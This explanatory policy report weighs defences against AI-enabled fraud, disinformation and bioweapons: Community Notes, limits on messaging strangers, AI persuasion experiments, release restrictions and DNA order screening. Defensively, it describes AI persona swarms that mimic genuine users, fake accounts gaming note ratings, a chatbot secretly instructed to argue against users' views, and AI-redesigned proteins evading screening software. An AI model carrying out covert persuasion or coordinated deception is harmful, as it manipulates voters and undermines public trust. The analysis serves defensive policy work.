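Likes and shares reward posts that get attention, whether or not they are true. Gizem Ceylan, Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood (2023) argued that this teaches people to share by habit. In their experiments with 2,476 people, the 15 percent with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 30 to 40 percent of the false news shared. When the researchers rewarded participants for sharing accurate stories, the participants kept favoring accurate stories after the rewards stopped.

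Laura Globig, Nora Holtz and Tali Sharot (2023) gave 951 participants in six experiments simulated social media feeds, some with "trust" and "distrust" buttons beside or in place of the usual "like" and "dislike". The new buttons widened the gap between the percentage of true posts and the percentage of false posts that people shared, without reducing engagement.

Both teams ran online experiments, and no large platform has tested accuracy rewards on its whole feed. The experiments also included no paid opponents. On a real platform, the Westhaven team's 300 accounts could press "trust" on every hospital story, and genuine users who found the story convincing would do the same. The buttons therefore depend on how well people judge content and how well the platform keeps out fake accounts.

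### Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, lets volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and the platform shows it to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The software estimates this by fitting all the ratings to a formula:

Predicted rating = m + r + h + (v × w)

Here *m* is the average rating, *r* is how generous the rater usually is, *h* is how helpful the note is, *v* is the rater's viewpoint and *w* is the note's slant. If only one political side likes a note, the match between *v* and *w* accounts for the high ratings and *h* stays low. If both sides like it, only a high *h* can explain the ratings. On a scale where "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, a note normally appears once *h* reaches about 0.4.

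Notes can deal with posts that are true but misleading, which a check for false statements would miss. Under the headline "How Long Does the Hospital Have Left?", a note could link to the council's contract. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which reposts fell 46 percent after a note appeared and another in which the average reduction in spread was 62 percent. Both studies observed real posts on X but did not assign notes at random.

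Notes often appear after a post has already spread widely. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), successful human notes took a median of 5.9 hours to be rated helpful. If a post has already had half the reposts it would get without a note, a note that cuts the rest by 46 percent prevents 23 percent of the total. If the post has already had 80 percent of them, the note prevents only 9 percent.

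Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose Community Notes, which people still rate. Miller and colleagues, who work on the feature for the company that runs X, describe the largest such program. In June 2026 it wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those rated helpful. On posts where someone else also wrote a note, it was first 60 percent of the time. The number of helpful notes per day, from people and AI together, rose 86 percent in the year after AI writers began. Of the posts that received a helpful note, 42 percent had no human-written note, so AI probably added many that nobody would have written otherwise.

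Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X and got more modest results:

| | Human notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Rated helpful | 18.0% | 13.1% |
| Rated not helpful | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Median time to be rated helpful | 5.9 hours | 7.4 hours |

Their program submitted notes later than people did, so its notes collected fewer ratings, which the scoring system penalizes. X's program can start earlier because it has earned access to a larger feed of suspicious posts. The median post in that feed is about three hours old, compared with ten hours in the smallest feed. The two results are therefore compatible, and early access seems to matter as much as good writing.

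AI can't supply the raters that Community Notes needs. A note needs about ten ratings to appear, and 54 percent of the notes still waiting for a verdict have fewer than that. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) lists coverage and speed as persistent problems. X's program tries to save volunteers' time by deleting notes with poor early ratings, and it used only 22 percent of all ratings.

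Attackers could also become raters. The formula treats agreement between raters with opposing viewpoints as a sign of quality, but it infers those viewpoints from past ratings. An operator could have 100 AI accounts rate like conservatives and 100 like progressives for several months, then have all of them approve the same false note. X requires contributors to have a verified phone number, but phone numbers are cheap. The system's security therefore depends on how hard it is to get accounts in bulk.

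### Cutting off advertising income

Some people publish false stories only for money. In 2016, young people in the Macedonian town of Veles ran websites with invented American political news and earned income from ads. An advertising network can refuse to place ads on such sites. Wajeeha Ahmad and colleagues (2024) found that advertising largely finances misinformation websites, and that most company decision-makers they surveyed did not know their companies' ads appeared on these sites but wanted to avoid advertising there.

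As with scams, cheaper content makes partial measures less effective. If an article cost $20 to write and earned $30 in advertising, cutting its income by 90 percent would leave a loss of $17. If AI writes the article for 10 cents, the same cut leaves a profit of $2.90. To make the article unprofitable, advertising networks would have to cut off nearly all its income, including income from copies of the website that publishes it under new names.

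A platform can also refuse to sell advertising to publishers of false news. After Facebook banned advertising by fake news sites, sharing of false stories about childhood vaccines fell 75 percent on Facebook relative to Twitter, according to a 2018 study by Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker. This is field evidence, but other changes at Facebook in the same period may have contributed to the drop.

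Schroeder and colleagues also want platforms to stop paying for engagement from fake accounts and to publish audited figures on bot traffic. The Westhaven team has a paying client, so losing advertising income wouldn't stop it.

### Conversations that need no forwarding

The measures described so far act on public posts or forwarded messages. They do not limit persuasion in private conversations, and large experiments show that AI is very good at this. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A conversation moved opinions 41 to 52 percent more than a 200-word message from the same model, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

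The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the most persuasive settings made them less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual made them less than one point more persuasive. With extra training, a small open-weight model was about as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o, so safeguards on commercial models won't keep this ability from the Westhaven team.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, and raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI also led people to sign petitions.

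These studies recruited people for the conversation, whereas *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people choose their own topics. The researchers built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for ordinary tasks for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants got a version with hidden instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used the normal version and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

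| | Hidden persuasion for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point | 21 points |

The hidden instructions failed partly because basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of participants never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Brief mentions also had little effect on the people who saw them. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on participants who received the argument, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants also noticed some bias and became less willing to recommend the chatbot.

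This is the best field evidence that attention limits AI persuasion, but it covers a chatbot that waits for its user to raise a subject. A fake parent on Facebook can write to a voter first and steer the conversation to the hospital. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) examines how people in the United States and Britain react to the prospect of such contact, and describes penalties for campaigns that use AI or set out to persuade, but a fake parent wouldn't admit to either. Romance scams show that some people will talk to a stranger for weeks, but those people expect a relationship, which few would expect from a conversation about hospital budgets.

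A platform can limit how many strangers each account may message. Suppose Westhaven has 20,000 voters, 3 percent of those contacted enter a real conversation, and one conversation in ten changes a vote. A disinformation team has 21 days, and the platform lets each account message 20 strangers a day.

| Accounts | Voters contacted | Conversations | Votes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20,000 (everyone) | 600 | 60 |
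| 10 | 4,200 | 126 | 13 |

Even if the limit were lowered to five messages a day, the 300 accounts could still contact everyone in the town. Cutting the number of accounts to ten would protect the town, so the limit should be combined with a rule that makes accounts scarce, such as a credential that allows one account per person.

Platforms could also limit the length and speed of messages from strangers. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues held the AI to about 50 words per message and a human typing speed, it was no longer more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. It still matched them, though, and it could talk to 600 people at once.

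### Coordinated AI personas

The same 300 accounts could work together in public. Schroeder and colleagues use the word "swarm" for a group of AI agents that keep the same identities over time, pursue a shared goal in different voices, adjust to people's reactions and need little supervision. Older botnets repeated the same message, so platforms could find them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. A swarm can have one account post about school lunches for a year before it mentions the hospital, while another argues with it and then pretends to be persuaded.

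The danger is a false impression of agreement. People adjust their opinions to what others around them seem to think, so a resident may give weight to what appear to be 40 separate neighbors without finding any one of them persuasive. This partly gets around the attention limit, because the team needs only a majority of the voices in a local group with 500 members, not a viral post.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as projections, and nobody has measured the effect of a full swarm on an election, though models can already do each task a swarm requires. Earlier operations drew little engagement, but that is weak evidence about how accounts that spend a year earning trust would perform. The table shows how well each measure would work against a swarm and what kind of evidence supports it.

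| Measure | Evidence | Private conversations | Many small accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding limits | Simulation and company figures | No effect | Weaker, since each account can start a new chain |
| Read and accuracy prompts | Field trials | No effect | Slow genuine sharers only |
| Rewards for accuracy | Online experiments | No effect | Weaker if fake accounts can vote |
| Community Notes | Field studies without random assignment | No effect | Work until fake accounts become raters |
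| Cutting advertising income | Field study of a related ban | No effect | Stops only operators who want money |
| Limits on messages to strangers | None of the studies here | Reduce contacts | Work only if accounts are scarce |

Schroeder and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for unlikely patterns of coordination, with outside audits. They see this mainly as a way to make attacks harder, since AI swarms can learn to imitate genuine movements. When deciding what to promote, platforms could also count only reactions from accounts with an independent history.

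### Why platforms may hold back

Most of these measures reduce user activity, which earns platforms advertising money. Twitter dropped its comment prompt after about two months, despite the 20 percent fall in sharing, because most of the added comments were very short and it had not led to more thoughtful posts. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on internal Facebook documents about a proposal to stop favoring posts likely to be reshared many times. According to one memo, Mark Zuckerberg would not extend the change if it significantly reduced interaction between users.

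Fake accounts make a platform look busier than it is, and Schroeder and colleagues doubt that market pressure alone will fix the problem, since users can't tell which accounts are fake. They expect platforms to limit manipulation only enough to keep people from leaving. Politicians may not push for more, because many of them benefit from the same techniques. But the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, which lets regulators ask for limits that a company would not choose.

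Platforms have copied Community Notes more readily, perhaps because it leaves posts up and lets the company avoid ruling on what is true. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems, and Meta stopped paying outside fact-checkers in the United States when it introduced its version. But a note on a divisive subject needs agreement across political lines before it is shown, so an accurate note may never appear on the posts where people most want one.

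### Costs to legitimate speech

Forwarding limits apply to flood warnings and protest invitations as much as to lies. They are fairer than removing posts in one respect, because nobody has to decide what is true. But they restrict people who don't own a newspaper or have money for advertising the most, since a candidate with money can still buy airtime.

Monitoring for coordination can hurt real movements, because parents who learn on the same evening that their hospital might close will also post similar things at once. If Westhaven's platform hid their posts as a suspected swarm, it would silence the people the team was imitating. Platforms should notify users whose accounts they flag and give them a quick way to appeal.

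Limits on writing to strangers would obstruct union organizers, campaign volunteers and reporters looking for witnesses. A platform could let them send more messages if they prove who they are, but a reporter's source or a dissident may need to make the first contact anonymously. A low limit for unidentified accounts would still let such a person write to one reporter, and would hinder the Westhaven team far more.

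## Dividing effort between restricting models and protecting targets

Supplier call-backs, payment holds, advertiser checks and message limits cost money that a government or company could instead spend on keeping capable models away from attackers. Restricting models here includes the safeguards developers build into them, as well as controls on the chips that run AI and on who may publish a model's weights.

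### Nonproliferation, resilience and delay

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to treat dangerous AI much as they treat nuclear material. They think AI favors attackers in biology, because a virus can spread long before anyone has a vaccine, and in attacks on infrastructure, because power and water companies may run unpatched software for years. Under their nonproliferation policy, governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smuggling, developers would protect model weights from theft, and AI services would refuse dangerous requests except from verified customers. They also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist, because nobody can take back a published model.

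Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are public. One advance that made training cheaper could undo the effort. They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, because it spreads the defense across many institutions. They cite software security as a precedent. For years anyone has been able to download tools that find flaws at a scale no person can match, and defenders came to rely on those tools. They concede that the early years were rough, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. They propose funding AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals and power grids as well as at technology companies.

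In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner notes that training the best model costs more every year, while matching any particular level of ability keeps getting cheaper. A government can monitor the few companies at the frontier. But to keep everyone from getting a particular ability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, it would have to monitor more and more people with smaller and smaller computers. Toner would instead use the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare defenses. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen this period.

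In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) describe a three-stage "Misuse Chain" in which an attacker acquires the capabilities he needs, his misuse causes harm, and society responds. They generally prefer measures at the later stages, because a bank or platform can see more than a model's developer can. But in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, they argue that restrictions on AI are justified when the harm is severe, other measures are weak, or a restriction would affect few honest users. The first stage also includes acquiring things other than AI, such as fake accounts and chemicals, so a check on who can buy those counts as a restriction in their scheme.

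The positions overlap. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time, and Toner thinks export controls on chips may work at the frontier. The positions differ mainly over how long a delay lasts, whether defenders use it, whether society can tolerate even one successful attack, and who should pay.

### Blocking misuse without blocking honest use

Almost any restriction on misuse also hinders some honest use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose two ratios for judging it. If a blocked honest user loses the whole benefit, their formula amounts to:

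Harm prevented per dollar of benefit lost = (M × H) / (U × B) × (t × x) / f

Here *M* is the number of misuses, *H* is the average harm from each, *U* is the number of honest uses, and *B* is the average benefit from each. The restriction catches a share *t* of the misuses, prevents a share *x* of the harm from those it catches, and blocks a share *f* of honest uses. The first fraction is the Value Ratio and the second is the Targetedness Ratio.

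Suppose people ask a chatbot to write letters about new bank details, and it receives one criminal request for every 10,000 honest ones. An honest letter is worth $1 to its user, and a criminal one causes only $500 of harm on average because most attempts fail. The table uses these invented figures to compare two restrictions.

| Restriction | Misuses caught | Honest uses blocked | Caught criminals who give up | Harm prevented per $1 of benefit lost |
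|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every such letter | 100% | 100% | All | $0.05 |
| Refuse every such letter | 100% | 100% | 1 in 10 | $0.005 |
| Close suspicious accounts | 50% | 0.1% | All | $25 |
| Close suspicious accounts | 50% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 | $2.50 |

Criminals can switch to open-weight models, which reduces the value of closing suspicious accounts and of refusing every request to write a letter by the same proportion. Closing suspicious accounts is worthwhile even if most criminals switch, but refusing every letter is not worthwhile regardless of how many do.

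Blunt restrictions can be worthwhile when the potential harm is severe. Suppose one biology question in 100 million comes from someone planning an attack, and answering it creates a one in 10,000 chance of an outbreak that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm from answering all 100 million questions is $1 billion. If each honest answer is worth $5, refusing them all prevents $2 of expected harm for every dollar of benefit lost. If nine in ten attackers find another model, the figure falls to 20 cents. But nobody knows the chance of an outbreak, and if it is ten times higher, refusing is worthwhile even when most attackers go elsewhere. People who agree on this calculation can therefore still reach opposite conclusions about the policy.

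### How long the window lasts

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly three to seven months, depending on the measure. Toner expected that an ability that first required a world-class computing cluster would run on a good gaming computer within a couple of years. Epoch AI has since measured a gap of a year or less for consumer hardware, so that delay has probably shrunk.

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude from the short lag that preparing defenses is the urgent task. Toner agrees, but also sees value in lengthening the lag slightly. A few extra months would help defenders who are ready to use them but do almost nothing for others.

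Mozilla used early access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, to find 271 of them in its Firefox browser, according to *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026). Mozilla can send repairs to Firefox users quickly, but a power company may be unable to shut down a control system to update it, or may depend on software whose maker has gone out of business. Rescorla expects attackers to stay ahead in the short term and would direct public money first to critical systems and to widely used open-source software that no large company maintains.

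*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes current work on threats from models like Mythos as crucial preparation for the next generation of models. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls efforts to build resilience "uneven and largely untested", so the case for resilience relies more on precedents such as software security than on results with AI.

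Governments have been slower than Mozilla. The White House issued new rules on buying synthetic DNA in November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in its own executive order. The rules take full effect only in October 2027, more than two years after the deadline, a delay several times the longest measured lag. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute such delays to the number of people who have to act. A president acting alone can restrict AI companies, but resilience needs laws, funding and cooperation between agencies. This explanation weakens their proposal, since a government that can't organize resilience will waste the window however long it is. They answer that governments will need to get better at ordinary policymaking anyway, because AI won't be the last technology that criminals misuse.

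### The American release restrictions of 2026

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement to give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result works like one.

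Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their essay when the order was still a rumor. They considered voluntary testing before release fairly mild, but warned that a government determined to hold back capabilities would need ever stronger powers. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on expected rather than demonstrated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The June withdrawal meets the last two criteria, and also the first if the government had no evidence of actual misuse. The move from voluntary testing to a forced withdrawal within one month supports their warning, though the government let the models return after 19 days.

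Nineteen days adds little to a window of three to seven months. A withdrawal can also slow defenders down if they lose the model they would have used to find flaws. The 30-day preview is more promising if officials pass what they learn to the people who maintain vulnerable software. Outsiders can't tell whether this happens, because the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the arrangement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

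### Why fraud is a poor guide to biological attacks

Payment fraud is so common that a bank can see within months whether a rule change helped. Banks recover some of the stolen money and can refund victims for the rest, so a defense that stops 90 percent of fraud is a success even though 10 percent gets through.

There is no such feedback for biological attacks. Nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so there are no losses to compare before and after a new defense. Suppose the chance of an attack is 2 percent a year and a defense halves it. The chance of a decade without an attack would be 90 percent with the defense and 82 percent without it, so a government that saw no attack in ten years would learn almost nothing about whether its money had been well spent.

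A single success could also be catastrophic, because a pathogen copies itself and an infection can't be reversed the way a bank payment sometimes can. If five groups try over a decade and a defense has a 90 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 percent. Adding a model safeguard that independently stops half of the remaining attacks lowers that chance to 23 percent. The same safeguard might not be worthwhile against invoice fraud, where the fraudster needs only one ordinary letter.

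This is the best argument for the position of Hendrycks and his co-authors, but it doesn't show that restrictions can last. It also depends on the safeguard and the other defense failing independently, and an attacker skilled enough to run his own open-weight model may also be better than average at getting past the other defense.

One lesson from fraud does carry over, which is to look for something the attacker needs that a model can't supply. In 2021, two researchers had a drug-discovery model look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Running on an ordinary laptop, it listed more than 40,000 candidates within hours, but a person would still have to make them. Anderljung and Hazell thought that checks by chemical synthesis companies probably mattered more than restrictions on such models, and Rescorla likewise expects most of the defense against chemical and biological weapons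 to happen in the physical world.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

For engineered pathogens, ordering synthetic DNA is the step most like a payment. Companies make the DNA to a customer's specification, and almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires it. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), by the American think tank IFP, compares more than 200 possible points of intervention, including pipettes and safety cabinets, and finds none as promising as synthetic DNA. About 200 companies worldwide make gene-length pieces, and they can see from each order who is buying and what they want.

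A supplier that screens compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. It can then refuse a suspicious order and report it to the police. The sequence check depends more on the attacker's skill, because AI tools can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar, and the new version may still work. A better protein design doesn't change who is placing the order, so it doesn't help an attacker pass the customer check, although AI can help forge the paperwork.

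In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether screening software could still recognize 5,505 natural and AI-redesigned proteins when their DNA was cut into short pieces. Their earlier work had shown that AI-redesigned proteins could get past the software, which its makers then updated. In the new study, two of the four programs still reliably recognized proteins from pieces of 50 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, and newer versions of the other two improved.

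The result is encouraging but narrow. Wittmann and colleagues chose redesigned sequences that at least three of the four programs had already recognized when whole, so they tested the effect of cutting them up, not how many redesigned proteins escape detection altogether. Several of the researchers also work for companies that sell DNA or screening software. They still expect this kind of screening to weaken as design tools improve, and say that software able to judge what a sequence does is not ready for use. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, a paper on a free screening system, similarly predicts that screening will limit access for many years while protein design gradually undermines it.

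For now, the larger problem is that many suppliers don't screen properly. IFP's researchers ordered a short fragment of the Ebola genome to a shared office, and no one asked any questions. IFP wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to check both orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. There are no real attacks to check IFP's model against, but in the model, screening achieves little while few suppliers take part and improves rapidly once coverage passes 50 to 60 percent.

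A simpler calculation shows why refusing an order isn't enough. Suppose 80 percent of suppliers screen orders, those suppliers catch 90 percent of dangerous ones, and the attacker can't tell which suppliers screen. One order then has a 28 percent chance of getting through. If a refusal only sends him to another supplier, his chance of success over five attempts is 81 percent. If the first refusal leads the police to stop him, it stays at 28 percent. If he knows which suppliers don't screen, he will almost certainly succeed.

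IFP compares this uncertainty to the kind created by LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had a tracker, so thefts fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2 percent of cars had one. IFP therefore opposes publishing a list of suppliers that screen.

The American policy of November 2026 makes some of these checks compulsory. Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify customers and report suspicious orders. New laboratory machines that make DNA must refuse any job that approved software hasn't authorized. Researchers who break the rules can lose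 federal funding for up to five years.

The policy doesn't cover buyers without federal money, and suppliers that serve only those buyers have little reason to pay for screening. It also leaves out machines that laboratories already own, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out in *Science* (summarized in Chinese in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Certification may also conflict with IFP's advice, because honest buyers need to know which suppliers qualify, and an attacker could use the same information to avoid them. A law covering every supplier would largely remove this conflict, and bills are pending in both houses of Congress.

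American rules alone can't reach the coverage that IFP's model requires, because the United States has about 25 percent of the companies that make gene-length DNA. Adding the European Union's 11 percent brings the total to 36 percent, and adding China's 33 percent brings it to 69 percent. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks access to the American market may lead foreign suppliers to screen without a treaty. IFP found that one German supplier adopted better screening because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

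### Who pays

Restricting models costs AI companies money and denies honest users some of the benefits. Taxpayers, hospitals and schools pay for protecting targets, though they did not create the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that making AI companies pay is more morally satisfying, but they think it produces a weaker defense.

Hendrycks and his co-authors would make developers presumptively liable for part of any major harm that someone causes with their AI. They prefer this to licensing because good safeguards change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. The threat of liability can influence a large company that controls access to its model, but it has much less effect on a foreign laboratory that has published its weights. Liability also can't cover the largest harms, since no company could pay for a pandemic that costs trillions.

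Like banks before refunds became compulsory, DNA suppliers get little of the benefit from the checks they pay for. IFP cites a British analysis estimating that each £1 spent on mandatory screening yields £3.50 in avoided harm, for a net gain of £150 million a year. This implies a cost of about £60 million a year, which suppliers would bear or pass on to their customers. The estimated benefit depends on how often someone would otherwise cause a pandemic, which nobody knows. Large manufacturers support a rule for everyone because suppliers that skip screening can undercut those that screen.

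The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in signing FAI's open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies are asking for a safeguard that others would operate, so a legislator could reasonably ask them to help pay for it. AI has already made one part of the work, checking customers, cheaper. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted checks cost $1.18 each, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate.

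### A procedure for dividing a budget

1. Find what the attacker still needs after the model has done its part, and who can withhold it. Fund that check first if it would stop a perfect impostor.
2. Decide whether a single success is tolerable. It may be if someone can reverse or compensate the loss, and if attacks are common enough to show whether the defense works.
3. Compare the time needed to build the defense with the time before attackers can get the relevant capability.
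4. Restrict models where steps 2 and 3 leave a gap. Choose restrictions that affect few honest users, and state what would end them.
5. Put the cost on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, or make them pay when they fail.

**Invoice fraud at Corran Builders.** The fraudster needs Corran to accept a new account number, and the firm can stop him by phoning to confirm such changes, which takes about ten hours a year. Losing $84,000 would hurt, but the firm could probably survive it, and its bank might recover some of the money. Open-weight models can already write the email, so restricting newer models would not give Corran time to prepare. Its security lead should spend nothing on detecting or restricting AI until the call-back rule works. After that, the firm should spend on passkeys and prompt software updates, because newer models change Corran's risk from hacking the most. If the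 government delays the release of a model that is good at hacking, Corran benefits only if it installs the fixes that software makers produce in the meantime.

An investment scammer on a social media platform needs an advertising account and, later, a way to receive payments. Meta estimated that it needs six weeks to begin verifying advertisers in a country, which is shorter than any measured lag of open-weight models. The losses can ruin a victim, but banks can refund some of them, and scams are so common that monthly checks would show whether verification is working. Nearly all the money should therefore go to verifying advertisers and blocking mule accounts. A small share could pay for AI developers to report the scam accounts and websites they find to platforms and banks. The platform should pay for most of the verification because it profits from the ads.

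An attacker planning a biological attack needs DNA, so checks on orders and customers come first here too. But even one successful attack would be intolerable, and the American rules will cover only federally funded buyers when they take full effect in October 2027. Restrictions on models are therefore justified in the meantime. Developers should filter requests for dangerous biological help, give verified researchers wider access, and delay publishing the weights of models that reach expert ability. A government could end the delay once nearly all suppliers in the main producing countries screen orders and pass independent tests.

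The time left to prepare may already be running out. Soon after the nonproliferation paper appeared in 2025, Toner wrote that models were close enough to helping novices make known pathogens that work on defenses should begin. Open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks, may not give useful help, but developers can't apply their filters to anyone who has downloaded one. Policymakers should therefore spend more on DNA checks than on restricting models, and put a substantial share of their spending into defenses that work even if both fail.

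Gronvall would spend more on vaccines and hospital readiness, and Toner also suggests stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. These measures help against natural outbreaks too, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes. They are also the slowest to build. Low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate COVID-19 vaccine coverage, even in what IFP calls the fastest vaccine rollout in history.
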